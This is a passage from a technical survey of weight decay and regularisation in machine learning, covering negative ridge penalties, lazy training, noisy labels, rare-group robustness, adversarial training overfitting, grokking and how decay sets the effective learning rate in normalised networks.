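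If the weak inputs already shrink the weights too much, the best explicit penalty is negative, because a negative penalty enlarges the weights and undoes part of the excess shrinkage. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the best explicit penalty for noise inputs as the usual best penalty minus the penalty that those inputs supply. In the 500-parameter example, the usual best penalty on the summed error is 125, so noise inputs that supply 200 would make the best explicit penalty −75.

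Kobak and colleagues simulated 64 examples in which every input had the same effect on the answer and a weak positive correlation with every other input. The best penalty coefficient became negative above about 600 inputs and was −150 at 1,000 inputs, with the error summed over the examples.

Hastie and colleagues had found that the best penalty is always positive, but their result assumes that the true weights bear no special relation to the directions in which the inputs vary most. In the simulations of Kobak and colleagues, the true weights point exactly along the strongest direction. Perfect alignment is unrealistic, but they argue that partial alignment is common, since methods that keep only the strongest directions often predict well on data of this kind. Hastie and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a model where each input is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables that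 determine the answer. More inputs average out the measurement noise, so as γ grows, the risk keeps falling and the best penalty approaches zero, even with noisy labels.

Later work has made the conditions more precise. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) derives the limiting risk for general combinations of inputs and true weights, and explains why the best penalty can be negative. It also shows that zero or negative regularisation can help certain two-layer networks. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) links negative penalties to high-dimensional problems with a moderately strong signal relative to the noise. In practice, a negative best penalty means that weight decay should be off.

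### How far the linear results carry to networks

A very wide network can behave like a linear model. If its initial weights are large enough, training changes each weight only slightly, so the output is almost a linear function of those changes. Researchers call this lazy training. The linear model has one input per network weight, and its kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. Unpenalised gradient descent then finds the minimum-norm fit for this kernel.

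To apply their risk formulas to such a network, Hastie and colleagues must also assume that its features, the inputs to the linear model, can be replaced by Gaussian ones with the same variances and correlations. They prove a version of this for one simple case, a layer of random weights followed by a suitable nonlinear function, where the risk matches the formula for uncorrelated inputs. In both their linear and nonlinear models, the features are fixed before training, whereas an ordinary deep network learns its features. Bartlett and colleagues state that their theorem does not apply directly even to lazy networks, because it requires features with independent components, which these networks lack. These results show that exact fits can be harmless and that penalties can be unnecessary, but they do not predict the best weight decay for a particular deep network.

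Learning features can change whether penalised or unpenalised training does better. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification problem with d input coordinates, of which only the first two determine the label. Those two are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for examples labelled +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for examples labelled −1. Every other coordinate is a random +1 or −1. A two-layer network with four ReLU units can solve the problem by computing |x₁| − |x₂|.

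They prove that the global minimum of the logistic loss with a very weak L2 penalty has a test error of at most about √(d/n), so the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to d. The kernel's error stays above a fixed level until the number of examples is of order d². With 1,000 coordinates, and leaving out constants, the network needs thousands of examples and the kernel needs millions. The penalised network can build units that respond only to the two useful coordinates, but the kernel has to combine a fixed set of random features, which fit the training examples largely through the noise coordinates.

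The theorem compares a penalised network with a kernel, and an unpenalised network matches that kernel only if its initial weights are large enough for lazy training. With smaller initial weights, an unpenalised network may still learn useful features, and the theorem does not rule this out. The result is therefore strong evidence that weight decay can be needed for good generalisation after a large initialisation, but weaker evidence about ordinary training.

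Wei and colleagues also prove that, for any homogeneous network, the margin at the global minimum of the penalised loss approaches the largest possible value as the penalty shrinks to zero. This guarantee is stronger than the one for unpenalised gradient descent, which may converge to a point with a smaller margin. However, it does not ensure that training reaches the global minimum. Their proof that training does so in a reasonable number of steps requires an infinitely wide two-layer network and a form of noisy gradient descent.

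One experiment tested the effect of the penalty on artificial data with 20 input coordinates and 200 training examples. Two-layer networks started from the same large weights and trained for 20,000 steps, either with a penalty of strength λ = 0.0005 or with none. Both groups fitted the training data within 50 steps. Averaged over 20 trials, the penalised networks moved further from their starting weights, reached larger margins and classified new examples more accurately. In the unpenalised networks, few units changed which examples they responded to, as expected under lazy training.

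## Noisy labels, rare groups, adversarial training and delayed generalisation

Deep networks, like linear models, can predict badly after fitting noisy labels exactly. Networks that fit their training data exactly can also fail on rare kinds of example, on images that an attacker has altered and, for a long time after fitting the data, on small arithmetic tasks. When they fail on rare or altered examples, their average accuracy on an ordinary test set can still be good. In the main experiments on these two problems, the failing networks already used weight decay at its usual strength, so the experiments test whether ordinary weight decay is enough, not what happens without it.

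### Wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues found that networks that fit partly random labels lose accuracy. This loss comes late in training. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) reports that a network first fits the correct labels, predicting the true class even for many mislabelled images, and later memorises the wrong labels. The same order provably occurs in simple linear models with many inputs.

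The gradient of the loss helps to explain the timing. Under cross-entropy, each example pushes up the network's score for its label with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. Suppose 10,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong, and the network gives 99% to the true class of every image and splits the rest evenly among nine other classes. The 40,000 correct labels then contribute 0.01 each, or 400 in total, while the 10,000 wrong labels contribute about 0.999 each, or about 9,990 in total. Wrong labels therefore account for 96% of the summed strength, so further training mostly fits mistakes.

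Early stopping ends training when accuracy on held-out validation data stops rising. It requires no extra training, but *Tackling Noisy Labels with Network Parameter Additive Decomposition* (2024) points out that it only selects the point in training when the network is closest to the best one for clean data. It cannot control which correct and incorrect labels the network has memorised by then.

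Other methods let training continue. Early-learning regularisation adds a term to the loss that counteracts the influence of wrong labels, so the network can keep learning from the correct ones. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) also describes methods that train only on examples that are probably clean. These methods discard few examples at first and more as training goes on, because networks memorise wrong labels late in training.

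Weight decay shrinks the weights that fit correct labels along with those that fit wrong ones. At ordinary strengths, it did not stop most of Zhang and colleagues' networks from memorising random labels, though well-tuned dropout can limit memorisation. Networks trained on partly wrong labels still do much better than chance, but getting the best result requires some limit on memorisation, which need not come from weight decay or dropout.

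### Rare groups

Average accuracy hides failures on groups that make up a small part of the data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied three data sets in which a misleading clue predicts the label for most examples:

- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
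- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. In only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs does a sentence with such a word follow from the first.

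Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max over groups g of (average loss on the training examples in g)

In a network that fits its training data exactly, minimising the average loss also minimises the worst-group loss. If the loss on every example is almost zero, so is the average loss in every group, and group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce.

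They fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the two image sets and BERT, a language model, on the sentence pairs. The standard runs regularised each model in the usual way, ResNet-50 with batch normalisation and an L2 penalty and BERT with dropout. The table shows test accuracy.

| Data set and regularisation | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
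|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
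| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, the networks fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, and group DRO did no better than ordinary training on CelebA and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues also report no gain on Waterbirds, but their figures show one of 17 points.

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. At these strengths the networks could no longer fit all their training examples, and which ones they failed to fit depended on the training objective. Ordinary training fit the rarest group poorly, so the penalty lowered its worst-group accuracy. Group DRO kept that group's training accuracy above 93%, and most of this carried over to new images. A strong penalty therefore helps rare groups only when the training objective also protects them.

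With group DRO, early stopping gave slightly better worst-group accuracy than the L2 penalty on both image datasets. Early stopping also worked for BERT on MultiNLI, where stronger L2 penalties gave results similar to or worse than those with no penalty.

Even in the regularised networks, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

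### Why reweighting wears off

A simpler way to protect a rare class is to multiply the loss of its examples by a constant. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images of each and weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 epochs their effect had vanished. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, and networks that differed only in their random start agreed on 78%. (The first figure compares majority votes of nine networks, which probably raises it.)

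The reason lies in the maximum-margin result for linear classifiers, where an example's pull on the weights fades as e^(−u) and u is its label times the model's output. Multiplying its loss by c changes the pull to c × e^(−u). One example on each side of the boundary then balance when

u₁ − u₂ = ln c

For c = 256 the difference is about 5.5. When the two values average 10, they are 12.8 and 7.2, so the boundary lies 1.8 times as far from the favoured example as from the other. This ratio falls as the weights keep growing, and is only 1.06 when the values average 100.

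An L2 penalty stops the network's weights from growing, so some of the shift remains, whereas dropout puts no limit on their size. This fits Byrd and Lipton's results, in which an L2 penalty of 0.001 restored part of the effect of the importance weights and dropout of 0.5 did not. Batch normalisation also restored some of it in a residual network, for reasons they could not identify. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account based on the implicit bias of gradient descent.

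Two further experiments make it less likely that this is an artefact of clean image data. The weights still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, since the network could fit the flipped labels too. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, but only after more than 100 epochs. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four, so in ordinary use the weights would still matter. Byrd and Lipton object to the L2 remedy because the engineer then controls the effect of the weights through the penalty strength, which is an unrelated setting.

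Larger models make the problem worse. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths on CelebA, reweighting the groups. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit all the data had a worst-group error above 60%, even though their average error was lower. The researchers attribute this to large models' tendency to find fits that memorise few examples. A network that relies on the background has to memorise only the few birds in unusual places, while one that relies on the bird may have to memorise many unclear photographs. In simulations, larger models did not have this disadvantage when the groups were the same size.

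### Later challenges on rare groups

If unequal group sizes cause the problem, an engineer can discard examples until the groups are equal. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 images, so this leaves 224 images, under 5% of the data. Byrd and Lipton had already found that subsampling, unlike reweighting, has a lasting effect on predictions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that a large model trained on a balanced subset did about as well, on average and on the worst group, as a small model trained on all the data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that this balancing lowers the worst-group error of maximum-margin classifiers when the inputs have heavy-tailed noise.

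Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, then compared the methods after more extensive tuning. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, batch size, weight decay and any method-specific settings, and chose the combination and stopping epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The table shows worst-group test accuracy. CivilComments is a set of online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not.

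| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Reweighted groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampled groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

In the 2019 study, ordinary training reached only 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, even after a search over penalty strengths and stopping times. Much of group DRO's original advantage on these image datasets therefore came from comparing it with badly tuned ordinary training. On MultiNLI, group DRO still leads by more than 8 points.

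These results don't show that regularisation is unnecessary, because every method in the table had tuned weight decay and a tuned stopping epoch, but they do weaken the case for strong penalties. Idrissi and colleagues found that subsampling was less sensitive to regularisation settings than the other methods and stayed stable over long training. It was also faster, averaging 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for group DRO. They also found that group labels matter most for choosing between models. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead of using group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

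### Adversarial training

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Adversarial training defends against this by training on attacked images:

minimise over w: Σᵢ max over small changes δ of loss(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

At each step, adversarial training searches for the change to each training image that raises the loss most, then updates the weights on the altered image. In the usual CIFAR-10 test, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong under such an attack.

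Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training overfits badly. They trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with weight decay of 0.0005. Its robust error, the error on attacked test images, fell to 43.2% just after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. The error on unaltered test images improved from 13.9% to 13.4% over the same period, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal the overfitting. Robust error also rose from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet, where the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255.

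Rice and colleagues then compared remedies on a ResNet-18. For each they tried a range of strengths and report the best.

| Remedy | Robust error at the end | Lowest robust error during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, using 1,000 held-out images | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| L1 penalty (on the sum of absolute weights) | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| L2 penalty | 51.4% or 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout (blanking out a square of each image) | 48.8% | 46.7% |
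| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Extra images labelled by another classifier | 47.1% | 40.2% |

Early stopping gave a final error at least 4.5 points lower than the L2 penalty, whichever of the two reported figures for the penalty is used. Weak penalties did not remove the overfitting. Penalties strong enough to remove it kept the network from fitting the training data well, and its robust error was worse. Combining early stopping with a penalty, cutout or mixup lowered the error by 0.4 points at most. Only the extra images lowered it much further, and even then the robust error fluctuated so much between epochs that the choice of stopping point still mattered.

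Some apparent progress had come from the choice of when to stop training. A newer method, TRADES, had a reported robust error of 43.4% against 8-step changes, which many took as a clear improvement on plain adversarial training. Plain adversarial training reached 42.3% with the same network and attack when it was stopped early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

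In adversarial training, overfitting from long training is separate from overfitting from model size. Doubling the width of WRN-28-10 lowered the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8% and the best robust error during training from 43.2% to 41.8%. Larger networks therefore still help, even though longer training hurts at every size.

### Grokking

In small arithmetic tasks, networks can fit their training data long before they generalise. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this phenomenon "grokking". They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to complete equations such as a ÷ b = c in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. The network received each number only as an arbitrary symbol and trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about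 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million.

Weight decay was the most effective intervention that Power and colleagues tried. On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, AdamW with a weight decay of 1 needed less than half as many training equations as most alternatives to generalise within 100,000 steps. More training steps can make up for less data, and vice versa. In the range of 25 to 30% of the equations, each percentage point removed raised the median training time by 40 to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% made training roughly 5 to 8 times longer.

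Later experiments measured how the delay depends on decay strength. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports the average step at which a network learning modular addition and multiplication together generalised on addition:

| Weight decay λ | Steps until generalisation | Steps × λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 |
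| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 |
| 0 | never | – |

For λ between 0.1 and 0.5, the delay is roughly proportional to 1/λ. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives this relation for linear models trained with momentum β, where the delay scales as (1 − β)/(ηλ). In these models, only weight decay acts on the parts of the weights that do not affect the training predictions, like the leftover (4, −3) component in the earlier linear example.

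Too much weight decay prevents learning. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a 12,000-parameter network learning addition modulo 10 generalised in 20% of runs without decay, 27% at λ = 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. An MLP in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) generalised faster as λ rose from 0.01 to 0.1, but at 0.3 and above its weights shrank almost to zero and its accuracy stayed at chance.

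The best weight decay strength (λ) varies widely between set-ups. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports 0.001 for an MLP trained with SGD and 5.0 for a transformer trained with AdamW, a 5,000-fold difference. Part of this difference comes from the learning rate (η), since the shrinkage per step, ηλ, differs by a factor of only about 170.

### Why weight decay speeds up grokking

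Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, linked delayed generalisation, or grokking, to the size of the weights. They induced grokking on images, text and molecules and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Networks can fit the training data at many weight sizes but generalise well only within a narrow range, so a network that starts with large weights generalises only after they shrink.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved a version of this for smooth homogeneous networks. If the initial weights are α times a standard size, weight decay shrinks them as αe^(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Until about

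t = (1/λ) ln α

the network stays in lazy training and predicts like a kernel method, which fits the training data but may generalise badly. It then moves quickly towards a fit with a small norm or a large margin. In their experiment on addition modulo 97, the learning rate was 0.002 and λ was 0.0001, so 1/(ηλ) is 5 million steps. The network fitted its training data in about a million steps and jumped to perfect test accuracy after roughly ten times as many.

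Whether the late phase of training helps generalisation depends on the data. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification task in which test accuracy reached 100% and then fell to nearly 50% with further training. They call this "misgrokking".

### Grokking without weight decay

The best-known grokking curve, which took close to a million steps, came from Adam with no weight decay. Power and colleagues chose that setting to show how late generalisation can begin. Lyu and colleagues also found that their networks eventually generalised perfectly without weight decay, but gradually rather than suddenly. Later findings that networks without decay never grok apply only to the length of training tested. The longest run mentioned in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* is 250,000 steps, and in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), none of five runs without decay generalised within 15,000 epochs.

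Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding errors explain many of the failures. To compute the cross-entropy loss, a program turns the network's scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which adds up e^score over all classes. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. So once the score for the correct class is about 16 higher than every other score, the program computes a loss of exactly zero, and the part of the gradient that comes from the correct class disappears. If this happens to enough examples before the network has learned the rule, the network stops learning.

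Scores grow that large because larger weights keep lowering the cross-entropy loss even after a network classifies every training example correctly. In the output layers, Prieto and colleagues found a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 between the updates and the existing weights, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Weight decay pulls in the opposite direction, which would explain why it is a reliable remedy.

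They tested this account by removing the problem in other ways, all without weight decay:

- Using 64-bit arithmetic in the softmax delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further, though with little training data it still failed.
- StableMax replaces e^x in the softmax with x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. An MLP trained on 40% of the additions modulo 113 then generalised, although it had stayed at chance with the ordinary softmax.
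- ⊥Grad removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights, leaving g − (w·g / w·w)w. With this change to SGD, a transformer learning subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no delay.

The weights grew substantially in the StableMax runs, so generalisation does not require the norm to shrink. This contradicts a simple reading of the weight-size account. ⊥Grad is weaker evidence against the need for restraint, because it restrains the weights without a penalty: its updates are at right angles to the weights, so the norm increases only slowly. Input coding also matters. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own separate symbol, memorising became harder, and the network generalised without regularisation or delay.

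Regularisation is still sometimes needed. Shallow networks grok without it when trained with squared error, which does not push scores ever higher, but Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings. Generalisation may also not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes an MLP that grokked without weight decay and later lost its ability to generalise, while a decay of 0.01 kept it stable. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), however, removing weight decay from a network that had already grokked a bracket-matching task reduced accuracy by only 0.009. The different tasks and training lengths may explain the difference.

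### Where weight decay itself is needed

Grokking comes closest to showing that a network needs weight decay to generalise at all. When a network trains on little data, with the ordinary softmax and for a realistic number of steps, weight decay can raise its test accuracy from chance to perfect. But more data, more steps or a different loss can remove the need for it.

An engineer who reweights classes, keeps all the data and trains a network without batch normalisation until it fits the data exactly needs something to stop the weights from growing. Of weight decay and dropout, only weight decay does this. The need disappears if the engineer subsamples the data or stops training early.

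The experiments with wrong labels, group DRO and adversarial training show only that some form of restraint is necessary. With group DRO, early stopping gave slightly better worst-group accuracy than a strong L2 penalty on both image datasets. In adversarial training, it gave a lower final robust error than either an L1 or an L2 penalty. Early stopping, however, depends on a validation set that measures the relevant kind of error. A validation set without group labels or attacked images would have led to longer training in the very cases where longer training did harm.

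## How weight decay changes the step size

Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel the effect of the size of the weights on the output. Weight decay usually still improves these networks, even though it penalises only that size. The main explanation is that weight decay keeps weight vectors short, and a step of a given length turns a short vector further than a long one, so weight decay acts as a second control on the learning rate.

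### Why the size of the weights stops mattering

Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum for every example in the batch. Batch normalisation subtracts the average of these sums and divides by their standard deviation. If all the unit's weights double, the sums, their average and their standard deviation all double, so the normalised result stays the same. Layer normalisation instead uses the sums of all units in a layer for a single example, so it cancels a rescaling of the whole layer in the same way. Researchers call such weights scale-invariant.

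Van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that an L2 penalty cannot simplify the function computed by a scale-invariant layer. Halving every weight in the layer cuts its penalty to a quarter without changing any predictions. The penalty still affects training because the size of the weights changes the gradient.

Write the loss as f(w), with f(αw) = f(w) for every positive α. Lengthening or shortening w leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along the weights:

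w · ∇f(w) = 0

Turning a vector that is α times as long through the same angle takes a movement α times as large, so the loss changes more slowly per unit of movement:

∇f(αw) = ∇f(w)/α

*Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (Li, Lyu and Arora, 2020) uses a toy loss with two weights, x²/(x² + y²), to study scale-invariant training. At the weights (1, 1) the gradient is (0.5, −0.5), and at (2, 2) it is (0.25, −0.25). Both gradients are at right angles to the weights, and the second is half as long. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step turns the weights by 0.05 radians at (1, 1) but only by 0.0125 at (2, 2). The turn is four times smaller because the gradient is half as long and the weight vector is twice as long. The effective learning rate under SGD is therefore η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector.

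### What happens without decay

A step at right angles to the weights always lengthens them. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared norm after a step is

‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

Let G be the length the gradient would have if the weights had norm 1, so that ‖g‖ = G/‖w‖. Each step then adds η²G²/‖w‖² to the squared norm. If G stays constant, the squared norm after t steps approaches ηG√(2t), and the turn per step, ηG/‖w‖², approaches

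1/√(2t)

The learning rate has cancelled out, so the angle the weights turn per step doesn't depend on which constant learning rate the engineer sets. That angle is about 0.01 radians after 5,000 steps and about 0.0025 after 78,000, the length of the usual CIFAR-10 recipe. A falling step size is often desirable, and many recipes lower the learning rate to get one. But van Laarhoven notes that this automatic decline is hard to control and can depend heavily on the first steps of training.

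### The balance that decay creates

Weight decay shrinks the squared norm by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step, while the gradient enlarges it. The two effects cancel when

2ηλ‖w‖² = η²G²/‖w‖²

which gives ‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ). Putting this norm into the formula for the turn, ηG/‖w‖², gives

turn per step = √(2ηλ)

The size of the gradient has cancelled out too. In the usual image recipe, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the weights turn by 0.01 radians per step, or a little over half a degree. With momentum β the formula becomes √(2ηλ/(1 + β)), which is about 0.007 for β = 0.9. (Van Laarhoven's paper prints the effective learning rate at balance as proportional to √(η/λ), but its own formula for the norm implies √(ηλ).)

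Earlier derivations assumed that the norm settles. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Spherical Motion Dynamics*, proved that it does if G changes slowly, and that it can settle long before the network stops learning. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a fixed learning rate, and the norm and turn of its weights closely matched the formulas.

The weight norm takes time to adjust when the learning rate changes. Cutting the rate by a factor k lowers the norm at balance by a factor of k^(1/4), and weight decay needs at least ln(k)/(4ηλ) steps at the new rate to shrink the weights that far. After a cut from 0.1 to 0.01 with λ = 0.0005, that is about 115,000 steps for plain SGD and 11,500 with momentum of 0.9. Until then, the weights turn more slowly than the formula predicts. In the standard ImageNet recipe, which cuts the rate three times, Wan and colleagues found that the angle the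 weights turn per step reached its new value within 15 epochs of the first cut, but after the later cuts it had not done so by the end of training. Dividing the weights by 10^(1/4), about 1.8, at each cut removed the lag.

At balance, doubling λ has the same effect on the turn as doubling η. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) likewise reports that, in normalised networks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a larger decay strength acted like a larger learning rate and improved accuracy up to a point, beyond which the networks failed. Li and colleagues cite a proof that training a normalised network with weight decay is equivalent to training it without decay at an exponentially growing learning rate, so decay is not strictly necessary for this purpose.

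Because G cancels, the weights of layers with very different gradients all rotate at the same speed. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) describes the same effect as a gradient-to-weight ratio that converges to √(2λ/η) in every normalised layer, so one learning rate can work for the whole network.

Decay can also make training unstable. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the gradient nearly vanishes but decay keeps shrinking the weights, so the effective learning rate climbs until a step overshoots. Li and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the full batch at every step. The network easily reached 100% training accuracy but could not stay there while decay was on. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) traces spikes in the loss to the same combination of normalisation and decay, and shows that decay shrinks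 normalised layers much more than an unnormalised output layer.

### The version for Adam

A common stand-in for Adam is sign SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η sign(g)

Each of the d weights moves by exactly η, so the step has length η√d however large the gradient is. This turns the weight vector by an angle of about η√d/‖w‖. The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖w‖ rather than η/‖w‖², and doubling the weights halves the angle, because the gradient's dependence on ‖w‖ no longer affects the step length. D'Angelo and colleagues derive this form and find that it also describes language models trained with AdamW, even though these are not scale-invariant.

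If the steps are on average at right angles to the weights, decay shrinks the norm as fast as the steps increase it when 2ηλ‖w‖² = η²d. The norm is then √(ηd/(2λ)), and the weights again turn by an angle of √(2ηλ) per step. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) derives the corresponding result for AdamW, whose running average of gradients multiplies this angle by √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)), about 0.23 at the usual β₁ = 0.9.

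This gives a second reason AdamW does better than Adam with an L2 penalty. Under the penalty, how far a layer's weights turn at balance depends on the size of its gradient, so layers learn at different speeds. Kosson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the turn varied about 30-fold between layers with the L2 penalty but was similar across layers with AdamW. AdamW's accuracy was about half a percentage point higher, and forcing the layers to turn at equal speeds under the L2 penalty roughly closed the gap.

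They also switched off weight decay under AdamW without changing the other settings. Accuracy fell from 92.2% to 91.1% for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, and from 72.1% to 69.3% for a small vision transformer on ImageNet. An optimiser that directly sets how far the weights turn at each step recovered the lost accuracy in both cases without weight decay, though the transformer needed light retuning. This is good evidence that these networks needed a suitable step size rather than small weights.

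The balance, in which ηλ sets how fast the weights turn, does not apply to every parameter. Engineers usually apply decay to weights but not to biases, the constants that units add to their sums, and the size of a bias update depends on η alone. When Kosson and colleagues varied η and λ but kept their product at 0.0005, accuracy on CIFAR-10 still changed noticeably, partly because the biases moved too fast at high learning rates.

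### Same norm and loss, different test error

D'Angelo and colleagues doubted that the effective learning rate explains everything, since it strictly applies only to scale-invariant networks and does not explain why a higher rate should improve generalisation. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without momentum or data augmentation, at learning rates of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.25, with either λ = 0.01 or no decay. After 250 epochs they set every learning rate to 0.001. The three runs with decay ended with the same weight norm and training loss, and so the same penalised loss, but their test errors differed, so the path that training takes must matter too.

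They then trained the network with many combinations of η and λ. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 test errors after 100 epochs, measured using a running average of the weights.

| λ | η = 0.001 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.05 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 25% | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 33% | 21% | 13% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.005 | 34% | 16% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 11% | 10% | 9% | 13% |

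At the smallest learning rate, weight decay made almost no difference. At the larger ones it cut the error by up to 14 percentage points, though too much decay at η = 0.15 brought the error back to its level without decay. Combinations with the same product ηλ gave similar errors. With ηλ = 0.0001, for example, the error was 11% both for η = 0.01 with λ = 0.01 and for η = 0.1 with λ = 0.001. The match was looser elsewhere, with errors between 13% and 16% for four combinations with a product of 0.00005.

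This grid gives a fairer comparison than ablations that only switch decay off, because the unregularised network gets its own best learning rate. The best error was 13% without decay and 8% with it. The network therefore needed decay for its best result, but not to generalise. However, the grid used only constant learning rates, and a suitable schedule might have closed part of the gap. The runs also had no augmentation, which might have reduced the benefit of decay.

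On Tiny-ImageNet, D'Angelo and colleagues report that the best product of learning rate η and weight decay λ is about 0.005, and that larger products over-regularise the network. The figure of 0.005 is probably a misprint. The largest values they tried were η = 0.25 and λ = 0.02, which multiply to 0.005, so no run had a larger product. The Tiny-ImageNet run they chose to illustrate the benefit of weight decay used η = 0.1 and λ = 0.005, a product of 0.0005, which is also within the range that worked best on CIFAR-10, about 0.0002 to 0.001.

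### A conjecture about noise

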